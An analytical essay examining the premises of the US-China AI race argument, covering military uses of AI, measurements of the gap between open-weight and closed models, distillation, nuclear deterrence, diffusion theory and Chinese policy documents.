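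It is much harder to judge how much military power this provides. Anthropic is describing its own product, and the number of bugs developers fix does not show how many would have been useful to an intruder, or what an intruder could have done with them in a war. Early access also helps defenders, as it did with Firefox, so the value of being first depends on whether attackers can exploit flaws faster than thousands of organisations can install the fixes.

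The NSCAI expected AI to help intelligence work more than any other national security mission, which makes sense because analysts have far more satellite images, intercepted messages and public documents than they can go through. But the published evidence is mainly goals and user numbers. One of Hegseth's projects aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Stanley says that up to 2 million people a week use GenAI.mil, compared with perhaps 80,000 users of any AI in the department before it. That is remarkably fast adoption for a large bureaucracy, but it does not show whether commanders now get better intelligence or get it sooner.

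### Inventions and the armies that use them

Historians of military technology object to premise 1 on the grounds that an invention rarely makes an army stronger by itself. In his 2010 book on how military innovations spread, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the countries that benefit are those that can both pay for an innovation and reorganise their forces to use it. Britain and France, for example, pioneered tanks in the First World War, and in 1940 the French army had many good ones. But Germany grouped its tanks into fast armoured divisions with radios and air support, and defeated France in six weeks.

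The NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* warned that even with the right technology, the US military would be at a disadvantage if it failed to adopt new ways of operating. Ukraine's drone branch provides some evidence that reorganising helps. The Unmanned Systems Forces have 2.5% of the army's personnel and account for 35% of hits on enemy targets, according to Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем* ("Unmanned Systems Forces"). The comparison is not entirely fair to other units, which have other jobs, such as holding trenches. But it seems unlikely that Ukraine would have got the same results by handing out the same drones and changing nothing else.

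The US has had the opposite experience. It leads the world in AI, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael estimates its lead over China at six months to a year. Yet Michael told a conference in November that the US had been "caught flat-footed" by the drone war in Ukraine, Hindustan Times reported. The Pentagon now has about 500,000 drones, while Ukraine expects to build eight to ten million this year. Michael also said that the American military is still conservative in using AI to fight. "We're not that sophisticated in doing these kinds of things," he said of AI-generated targets. To develop targets, the military relies less on AI than on intelligence reports, satellite images and other human-led work.

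His statement is a useful corrective to claims that AI already decides wars, but AI does play a part in American targeting. Planners used an AI targeting system to help prepare a February 2026 strike in Iran that hit a girls' school and killed more than 100 people. The US had mistaken the school for a military target. It has not released the findings of its investigation, so nobody outside the government can say whether the AI contributed to the mistake.

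### The reply that adoption is the race

Supporters of racing can accept everything Horowitz says and still want to hurry. If an army gains from AI only by reorganising around it, then it has to reorganise before its rivals do. Hegseth takes this view in his memorandum, where he describes adoption rates as "decisive variables". He told staff to rebuild each procedure as they would have designed it if today's AI had existed at the time. According to INSS, Michael has similarly complained that the Pentagon has historically used too little AI. Anthropic considers model quality the most important part of the competition, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

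This is a good reply because it explains how the US can lead in AI and still have been unprepared for drones, and it gives the Pentagon a reason to fix its own slowness. But it also changes what the race argument can justify. If adoption matters most, a lead of a few months in building models is worth less than better training, quicker purchasing and new tactics. Exempting civilian AI developers from safety rules would contribute little to any of these.

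Testing can also speed adoption. The NSCAI warned that if AI systems routinely fail, commanders will not adopt them, soldiers will not use them and Congress will not pay for them. A test that delays a system by a month could therefore lead troops to rely on it sooner. Supporters of racing can answer that, by Michael's account, the Pentagon has suffered more from using too little AI than from trusting it too much. Both problems are real, and the right balance probably differs greatly between a program that drafts contracts and one that picks targets.

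### Whether superintelligence would be different

None of this evidence directly tests Aschenbrenner's version. He could say that drones and today's chatbots reveal no more about superintelligence than early biplanes did about nuclear missiles. Many experts do expect very rapid change. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, in which more than half saw at least an even chance that, within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks, technological progress would become over ten times faster.

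The same paper reports two objections. One is that even a brilliant design has to go through procurement and production before anyone can use it. Aschenbrenner answered that robots would build more robot factories, which would speed up production along with research, though he admitted that nobody knows how much friction there would be. The other objection is from the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countries could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, superintelligence could transform conventional war and still leave a weaker nuclear power able to deter an attack.

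The Gulf War comparison also gives Aschenbrenner's argument limited support. The coalition won with guided bombs, tank sights and stealth aircraft that it had already built and trained its troops to use. A country two years ahead in superintelligence might have much better designs than its rival, but to win in the same way, it would also have to manufacture the weapons and train its forces to use them within those two years.

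## Whether being first gives a lasting advantage

Premise 2 of the race argument is that the country that leads in AI gains a lasting advantage. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the most extreme form, a "decisive strategic advantage", as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Being the only country with a powerful weapon does not automatically provide such an advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union took control of most of Eastern Europe in those years. Most supporters of racing want much less than world domination, but they expect the lead to last long enough for the leader to use it.

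### How a lead is supposed to grow

Bostrom's scenario depends on a small lead becoming a large one, because nobody could dominate the world with a lead of a few months in today's AI. First, the leader's AI becomes good enough to speed up AI research. The gap then widens, because each improved system helps to build the next one, and rivals with weaker AI get less of this help. Finally, the leader uses its better AI to build weapons or gain economic power before the others catch up.

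Researchers call very fast self-improvement of this kind an intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes how AI could improve its own software, the design of its chips and the factories that make them. The paper suggests that coding agents, which already do much of the engineering at AI companies, may be an early stage. It also quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely unless people agree to slow down. The philosopher David Thorstad disagrees, partly because good ideas tend to get harder to find as a field advances.

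Bostrom thought the leading project's advantage would depend mainly on how long AI took to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this took days or weeks, the leader would probably complete the transition before the next project started it. If it took decades, several projects would go through the transition at the same time and none would get far ahead.

Fast progress alone does not make premise 2 true. If rivals speed up as much as the leader does, everyone gets better AI sooner and the order stays the same. It therefore matters how large the gap is now and whether it is already widening.

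### How far ahead the United States is

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. The best American models are closed, so customers can use them only through the company that owns them. Researchers therefore often use the gap between open and closed models as a rough measure of the gap between China and the US.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how much earlier a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

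The gap between open-weight and closed models is larger in cybersecurity. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) estimated it at six to seven months, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. OpenAI's closed models had scored 157 in March and 162 in April. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some scores on this index come from only a few tests.

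Several other organisations have measured the gap. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined one Chinese model on a range of tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI tracks general ability in *Open-weight models*. Mozilla, which advocates open models, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The table lists these results beside officials' statements.

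| 2026 | Who | What they compared | How far behind China is |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Treasury Secretary Bessent | the overall lead | 3 to 6 months |
| April | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, many tasks | about 8 months |
| May | Epoch AI | open and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| July | AISI | open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September | Mozilla | open and closed models, length of task | about 4.4 months |
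| September | President Trump | the overall lead | at least a year, perhaps up to two |
| October | Epoch AI | open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| November | Emil Michael of the Pentagon | AI development | 6 months to a year |
| December | Raschka | open and closed models, general ability | about 3 months |

Some of the differences come from timing. A model falls further behind every day until its maker releases a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, although the model had not changed. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026).

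The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of tests and finds a gap of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. One likely reason is that companies can prepare their models for tests they have seen. Percentages are even less reliable than months, because strong models all score near the top of an easy test but spread out on a harder one. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at only 3% in October, because DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 on one set of tests and Anthropic's scored 83.4. In November, on a different index, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65.

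Officials may also be counting models that the public cannot use, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with such models. But no published test shows a lead of close to two years, and neither Trump nor Michael explained how he had arrived at his figure. Trump also had a reason to give a high figure, because he was telling reporters why he did not want to share AI with China. CBS News quoted him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

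These results don't show the gap steadily widening, as we would expect if AI research were already speeding up for the leader alone. Epoch AI measured an average gap of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. In hacking, AISI found that the gap had narrowed from six to ten months for most of 2025. A constant gap in months can still mean a growing gap in ability if progress is getting faster. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed in July that Kimi K3 was about six months behind and added that "the months are denser now".

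### Copying and theft

Distillation may be one reason the gap stays small. As *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) explains, a company sends many questions to a stronger "teacher" model and trains its own "student" model to reproduce the answers and the reasoning, without needing access to the teacher's parameters. Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford project that taught a small model to follow instructions for $600. The project started from a model Meta had already trained, so distillation makes catching up cheaper but does not replace all the earlier work.

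On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted distillation", The Korea Times reported. Several leading Chinese companies deny relying on it. Stealing a model's parameters could reduce a lead more than distillation, because spies could take a model that the company had never released. Some analysts cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

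Supporters of premise 2 can reply that copying keeps a rival close but does not put it ahead. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep gaining the ability to do new and more valuable tasks. Copying may also work better for some skills than for others. Kimi K3 came close to American models on popular tests but was much weaker at hacking and mathematics, which The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes as a possible sign of distillation. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude explains some, but nowhere near all, of Kimi K3's ability, since Moonshot also built a much larger model than before. If he is right, preventing distillation would slow Chinese companies but not stop them.

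The leader can also make copying harder. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October, and companies increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months if these measures work. Companies with closed models may also gain an advantage by training on their own users' feedback, which rivals lack, according to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026).

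A company could go further and use its best model only for its own research. Rivals would then have no outputs to copy and would have to steal the model or work out the methods themselves. But the company couldn't sell access to the model. As a compromise, Elbaum proposes giving the Pentagon each important new model for a period before the public gets it.

### What a six-month lead is worth

The table shows a simple calculation of how much copying would affect the leader's advantage if it started six months ahead. The advantage is measured in months of progress at today's pace.

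| | Start | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research continues at today's pace and the rival copies everything in six months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Research triples in speed for the leader alone and the rival copies nothing | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| Research triples in speed for the leader, but the rival still copies everything in six months | 6 | 18 | 18 |

At today's pace, the leader has each new ability to itself for six months. That lead is valuable for finding flaws in software, which an AI model can do within weeks. It helps very little in designing a warship, because the rival will have the same AI long before anyone has built the ship. The lead also limits how long the leader can pause, since the rival would catch up in six months.

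Amodei likewise writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies they favoured implied that a bigger lead was always better.

If the leader's research triples in speed and the rival copies nothing, the leader makes 36 months of progress in a year while the rival makes 12. A 6-month lead grows to 30 months after one year and 54 after two. This is the intelligence explosion that believers in a decisive advantage have in mind. It requires the leader to keep both its models and methods secret for a long time.

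If the rival can copy the leader's work with a six-month delay, the lead triples and then stops growing, even when the leader's research is three times as fast. After a year, the rival has everything the leader had at the halfway point. It is still six months behind, but each of those months now contains three times as much progress. The result is the same if the rival copies only the AI that speeds up research, because from then on it also works three times as fast.

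If a rival copies the leader's AI within six months, the leader doesn't get the one to three years that Aschenbrenner thought could be decisive. But six months might be enough for a cyberattack that does lasting damage.

### Whether nuclear weapons would cancel the lead

Even if the lead did grow, the leader would still have to turn it into power over countries that have nuclear weapons. In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon doubts that AI could do this, because a nuclear-armed country can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy compared with America's and thousands fewer warheads, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon concludes that a country made rich by AI would have the same difficulty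 conquering a nuclear power, even one that had fallen far behind it.

The leader could get around this only by destroying its enemy's nuclear weapons before they were used or by stopping nearly all of them from reaching their targets. To destroy them, it would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work correctly in an operation nobody could test beforehand, and the defender could make it harder by adding decoys. A missile shield would have to stop missiles that change course unpredictably. A determined enemy might not use missiles at all and could instead smuggle a small bomb into the country, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

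Hacking seems a more natural use of AI, but Fearon expects that it would disable an enemy's command system only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. Governments can also isolate command systems from outside networks and use printed codes. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds, though he considers this fanciful.

His case is less reassuring about smaller conflicts. He thinks a country able to shut down its enemy's military networks while protecting its own could gain a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a while. Better targeting could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so many others would have to rely on a nuclear ally or on their own conventional forces.

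The main weakness in Fearon's argument is that defenders would need time to build decoys, hide weapons or rewire their command systems, and a rival whose research had sped up several times over might act before they finished. This is a serious worry for a country with a small, land-based arsenal, but less so for the US, Russia and China, which already have missiles on submarines. The attacker would also need time to build a great deal of new equipment.

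In the same collection, Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage add that a government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent might strike first, even if it is mistaken. That risk makes a large lead more dangerous but no more likely to last.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

A country could also use a lead in AI to gain economic power without defeating anyone. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first is the best way to gain it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he tests the common view that countries rise by dominating new industries early and collecting the profits before others can compete. He finds that the history of three industrial revolutions fits a different explanation, which he calls diffusion theory. Under this theory, the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, which are useful in almost every industry, and go to the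 country that spreads them most widely over several decades.

In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in the chemical industry. But the US became the leading economy, which Ding attributes largely to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through American factories. A century later, Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips and consumer electronics. Many people expected Japan to become the world's leading economy, but it didn't, and the US spread computers more widely. Ding argues that the US did better in both cases because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who could put the technology to use.

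In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) apply Ding's theory to AI. They argue that most factories, hospitals and banks would benefit more from using a nearly leading model everywhere than from having the best one, and that China may already be years ahead in doing so. The market gives this view some support. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla found seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for software developers, were Chinese open-weight models in August 2026. But closed models took 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025. The dates differ, and OpenRouter is only one marketplace, but developers seem to use cheap models for a lot of work and still pay much more for the best ones when quality matters.

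AI might also break the historical pattern. Engineers had to adapt machine tools to each factory, but if AI agents can do that kind of work, the country with the best models might also spread them fastest, and in much less than several decades. This is plausible for work that people already do on computers, but less so for a hospital, which also has to retrain its staff and win its patients' trust. If Ding's pattern holds, a country can still gain a lasting economic advantage from AI, but mostly by having a workforce that knows how to use it. A rival would need much longer than six months to develop the same skills.

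## What China is doing with AI, and how its rivals describe it

Premise 3 of the race argument is that China is competing for the same lead in AI and would use it to harm others. People who accept this premise usually believe that China wants to build AGI before the US does, that it wants AI for its armed forces, and that other countries would suffer if it led. There is much stronger evidence that China wants AI for its armed forces than that it wants to build AGI first. Whether other countries would suffer depends a good deal on the country.

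In 1957 the US Air Force wrongly forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the US planned to deploy. A Foreign Policy article that the news site Minval republished in Russian argues that Washington may now be making a more basic mistake about China by watching how well Chinese models perform, when Beijing cares more about how widely people use them.

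### What the Chinese plans contain

China's main policy on the use of AI is *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, usually called AI Plus, which the State Council, China's cabinet, published in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, daily life, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Minval notes that it is unclear what these percentages measure. Smart devices include cars, phones and household appliances, so China could probably reach 90% without building a frontier model.

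The plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. Most of its projects are in more ordinary areas, such as crop breeding, elder care, teaching and government paperwork. A companion plan for factories, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, includes selecting 1,000 "benchmark enterprises". One company in Guangdong province already saves more than $140,000 a year by checking the quality of its products with a model trained on images from smart cameras. The consultancy IDC estimated that almost half of Chinese industrial companies had adopted specialised models or agents by mid-2025.

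The State Council also asked for breakthroughs in AI chips and in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. These requests are weak evidence that the government means to train frontier models, because running ordinary AI for 1.4 billion people would also take a great deal of computing power.

In March 2026 China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities until 2030. The plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, according to the economist Martin Chorzempa in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments. General AI gets part of one sentence, which Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* translates as a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

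Trivium, a consultancy, calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document. A commenter in the forum thread *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* disagrees, saying the term has been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. The dispute matters less than it seems because the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and can mean a tool with many uses rather than AGI in the American sense.

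The government also publishes an annual work report, and the 2026 report leaves out AGI. The writer Johanna Costigan concludes in DigiChina that Chinese leaders consider general AI worth researching but not urgent. This seems the most natural reading of the two documents, but both are public, and a government with a secret AGI project would not announce it in either.

### Low spending and high ambitions

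A serious attempt to build AGI would be hard to hide completely, because at present it requires enormous data centres. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, compared Chinese and American spending in testimony to a House committee. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. They would spend an average of about $160 billion each, about nine times what Alibaba would spend in a year.

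The gap is also wide among companies that mainly build models. The Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion by the time Transformer compared it with OpenAI, which had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. The Chinese government also had not gathered the country's computing power in one place, a step Transformer considers necessary for a state-led AGI project. The Five-Year Plan includes a national computing network, but Trivium's Kendra Schaefer says its purpose is to send work to data centres that have spare capacity.

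Low spending is better evidence of what China can do than of what it wants. Chan explains that Chinese developers have less capital than their American rivals and cannot freely buy the best chips. They have responded by making models more efficient, for example with designs that use only part of a model for each piece of text. A company that badly wanted AGI but could not get enough chips would probably do much the same.

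Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said he hopes to create AGI, and the heads of Zhipu and Alibaba have expressed similar ambitions. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will produce AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao both think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. That view suits China, which installed 354,000 industrial robots last year, more than the rest of the world combined.

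### The argument that the AGI race is American

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, argues in his paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the race with China for lasting dominance is largely an American story. He and the researcher Kristy Loke made a shorter version of the case in The Wire China in 2025, concluding that there is a race to AGI, but that "it is being run between U.S. companies". They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close and that its leaders had not made AGI a national goal, and they saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. American companies, by contrast, were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AGI while citing the danger of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

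Their conclusion has some support. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also denies that the US and China are currently in such a race, and the Chinese government has made it harder for its own companies to get good chips. When the US allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying it, according to *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* by Graylin, who spent 35 years building American technology businesses in China. Graylin took remarks by the US commerce secretary to mean that Nvidia had not yet sold any. A government determined to reach AGI first would be unlikely to restrict these purchases, unless it cared even more about ending its dependence on American chips.

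The best evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's view comes from Chinese AI companies. A country can be in a race to AGI without an official plan for one, since companies are doing the racing in the US too. Several Chinese companies also say they aim to build AGI, and their best models are only months behind. Outsiders could also miss a breakthrough. Graylin says that neither the American nor the Chinese government knew much about what DeepSeek had achieved before it became famous in January 2025.

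The Five-Year Plan's language is also more competitive than the phrase about exploring general AI suggests. Chorzempa found military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions", and talk of winning "the strategic initiative" amid "fierce international competition". He considers the plan strikingly similar to the White House's AI action plan in this respect. The planners also promise "extraordinary measures" to make China self-reliant in key technologies. Chan describes China's effort to build its own chip industry as "Manhattan Project-like", so the closest Chinese counterpart to an AGI Manhattan Project may be a programme to build the hardware AGI would need.

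This evidence shows that Beijing is competing hard in AI and that its companies could pursue AGI quickly if they had more chips, but not that Beijing is trying to build AGI first. Chinese leaders might still change their minds. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually recognize the importance of AGI, and plans written before that happens cannot disprove his prediction. His version of the race argument therefore depends on a forecast about Chinese policy, while the policy so far fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's account better.

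China's rivals may still worry about a race to spread AI through the economy. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* agrees that the Five-Year Plan puts broad use ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier, but tells American and European officials to treat the plan as a warning. It expects the plan's technologies to bring China geopolitical leverage as well as growth. If Ding is right that the country that spreads a technology most widely gains the most, spreading AI could be a more effective way to compete than racing to AGI.

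### "Intelligentised" warfare

The evidence that China wants military AI is much more direct. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), describe their modernisation as three overlapping changes. Mechanisation provides tanks, ships and aircraft. "Informatisation" connects them through sensors and networks, so a ship can fire at a target an aircraft has found. "Intelligentisation" adds AI, which can sort the information, help commanders choose a response and control uncrewed weapons.

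The Five-Year Plan tells the PLA to pursue all three together. Janes, a defence intelligence company, reads the military part of the plan as prioritising the shift towards intelligentised warfare. The Chinese text supports this reading, as it calls for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and of ways to counter an enemy's. It also calls for better use of military data, because AI systems need many examples to learn to recognise ships or aircraft.

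Another chapter is about moving civilian technology into the armed forces, a policy that Western analysts usually call military-civil fusion. The planners want to make it easier for the PLA to adopt advanced civilian research, make military and civilian standards more compatible, and ensure that major infrastructure meets defence requirements. Taken literally, the infrastructure requirement could include large data centres. Kahl and Mitre count military-civil fusion among China's advantages, but it may work less smoothly than the name suggests. Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, makes a similar point in DigiChina about the plan's repeated demand that companies take the lead in innovation. He thinks Chinese leaders repeat it because they have not yet solved the problem.

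It is harder to find out what the PLA has bought. The public contracts from 2020 that CSET examined covered autonomous vehicles and AI for reconnaissance, electronic warfare and predicting when equipment will need repair. These contracts were a small share of the total, and the PLA may have bought very different systems since. It is also hard to tell from contracts whether soldiers can use the equipment well, which Horowitz's work suggests is at least as important as having it.

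Graylin believes China could have an advantage in how quickly its military gets new models. He writes that the US military can take more than a year to certify a model for classified work, while Chinese agencies face far fewer testing delays. He cites reports that Americans planned recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old version of Anthropic's Claude. If he is right, Chinese officers might sometimes have newer models than American officers do, even though American companies are ahead. But he gives no example of the PLA using this advantage, and quick approval does not make a model reliable.

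The Pentagon's version of the race argument needs only a modest form of premise 3, that adversaries are trying to gain an advantage from military AI. Chinese official texts largely confirm it. They also closely resemble American ones, since Hegseth too wants to bring commercial AI into the armed forces as quickly as possible. This is the security dilemma that Scharre warned about, because a Chinese planner could quote Hegseth's memorandum to justify more spending on drones, just as an American could quote the Five-Year Plan.

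### "Democratic" and "authoritarian" AI

Many supporters of racing argue that it matters who wins because AI will take on the character of the government that controls it. OpenAI told the Trump administration that the right policies would help AI "built on democratic principles" prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.) *Against racing to AGI* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first. Their companies would benefit from policies based on this belief, but that does not make it wrong.

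The contrast is easiest to defend in China's treatment of its own citizens. In Xinjiang, police have combined cameras, checkpoints and phone data to pick out Uyghurs and other Muslims for investigation and detention. In AI Plus, the State Council asks for more AI in "public security early warning" and in the management of cyberspace, including "precise identification of information" and real-time handling of risks. Some of this is ordinary police work or protection against fraud, but the Chinese government also treats political criticism as a risk, and the same tools would help censors find and remove it faster.

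Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, who want more cooperation with China, acknowledge that Chinese open models often come with restrictions, including censorship of sensitive political topics. Since 2016, government campaigns have targeted misinformation, online abuse and other content that regulators dislike, according to Mei Danowski, a cybersecurity analyst writing in DigiChina. Democracies misuse surveillance too, but their citizens, unlike China's, can usually rely on independent courts, newspapers that report the abuse and elections that can remove the government.

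The claim that Chinese AI companies simply do what the state tells them is less accurate. Graylin describes companies that compete fiercely with one another and earn money in different ways. MiniMax gets about 70% of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad, while Z.ai gets more than 60% from installing its models on business customers' own computers. In his view, they publish open models for commercial reasons, such as attracting researchers or selling cloud services, but the state can still direct them when it believes important national interests are at stake.

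The Chinese government may not usually need to give orders. Charles Sun of Yale writes in DigiChina that some data centres running Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half, and that the finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the Five-Year Plan was final, because public contracts in effect required it. American companies also respond to subsidies and government contracts, but they have more ways to refuse and can sue the government if they think it has exceeded its powers.

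### Who would be harmed

A government that represses its own people will not necessarily attack other countries, so premise 3 needs separate evidence about China's behaviour abroad. Taiwan has the clearest reason to worry. The Five-Year Plan commits China to "national reunification" and to keeping the initiative in the Taiwan Strait, and Fearon thinks better AI targeting could help China in the early stages of an attack. A Chinese lead in military AI would be dangerous for Taiwan, and for countries that might have to defend it, even if nobody ever built AGI.

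A Chinese open-weight model may avoid questions about Chinese politics, but a company in Brazil or Kenya can retrain it and run it on its own computers, where Beijing cannot switch it off. A company that uses a closed American model can lose access more easily. Minval reports that in June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its best models worldwide to comply with sudden US export restrictions. For some countries, depending on the US may therefore look at least as risky as depending on China.

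Open-weight models create another danger, which has little to do with the Chinese government's intentions. In August, Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because it was concerned about the model's hacking abilities. Within days of the release, a developer had published a version without the built-in safeguards, and nobody can withdraw such a copy once it is public. An American open-weight model with the same abilities would create the same problem, so the danger is a reason for caution about releasing powerful models rather than for defeating China.

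Chinese officials promise to treat AI as an "international public good" and to help poorer countries build their own AI capabilities. Some of those countries have already benefited from cheap Chinese models. But China gives up little by making this promise while it is behind and wants foreign customers, so the promise is weak evidence of how China would behave if it had a large lead.

### Where the contrast becomes a stereotype

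Kerry McInerney, who followed coverage of the AI race in 2022 and 2023 for the AI Now Institute, argues that American talk about China often draws on older racial fears. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, she says that some writers present the race as a clash between civilisations whose values can never be reconciled, and that others repeat the fear of the "Yellow Peril", an old European and American idea that Asian people would overrun or control the West. She connects this with American anxiety about Japanese technology in the 1980s, although Japan was a democracy and an ally.

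Her examples of civilisational thinking include a US Air Force general, Richard Moore, who suggested in 2023 that American military AI would be more ethical because "our society is a Judeo-Christian society". She also cites the journalist Craig Smith, who traced China's supposed advantage in AI partly to Confucius and wrote that Chinese citizens accept limits on their freedom "with a docility that surprises Western observers". These claims attribute policy to culture alone, which makes cooperation seem pointless because a government cannot change its country's ancient philosophy. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, found similar rhetoric after the release of DeepSeek's R1, when an executive at the defence company Palantir told analysts that America was "at war with China".

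McInerney also warns that fear of a foreign state can turn into hostility towards people who merely seem to belong to it. In 1982, at the height of anger over Japanese cars, two Detroit car workers beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman, to death. In 2018 the US Justice Department began its China Initiative against economic espionage, and MIT Technology Review later found that 88% of the people charged were of Chinese heritage. That figure alone does not prove that investigators chose people by race, because Beijing may well recruit among people with ties to China. But the magazine also found that the programme had drifted from espionage to cases with any connection to China.

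McInerney's argument is less convincing in places. She criticises Paul Scharre for comparing an arms race in speed to evolution, arguing that biological comparisons can suggest conflict between races. But Scharre was describing how any two armies, including two European ones, might automate in response to each other. McInerney did not set out to study how China uses AI, and she calls criticism of the Communist Party's authoritarian rule and violence legitimate. Her work is therefore a reason to reject claims about what Chinese people are like, but it does not weaken the evidence about Xinjiang or the PLA's plans.

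### How Chinese officials describe the United States

Official Chinese texts on AI tend to mention the US less than American ones mention China. OpenAI's proposals for the White House action plan named China more than 30 times. The plan, published in July 2025, raised concerns about political censorship in Chinese models and Chinese companies' influence on international standards, according to The Wire China. Graylin notes that China's plan for global AI governance, published the same month, does not mention the US. Chinese diplomats are blunter about specific measures, and the foreign ministry has repeatedly accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies.

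Chinese writers also make the race argument, citing American policy to justify China's own and as a reason for China to move faster. When the Five-Year Plan appeared, *Study Times*, the journal of the Communist Party's main training school, explained what "extraordinary measures" might mean. Its examples included the American CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories. The journal described such laws, in Trivium China's translation, as "unconventional means" of competing for "future industrial dominance".

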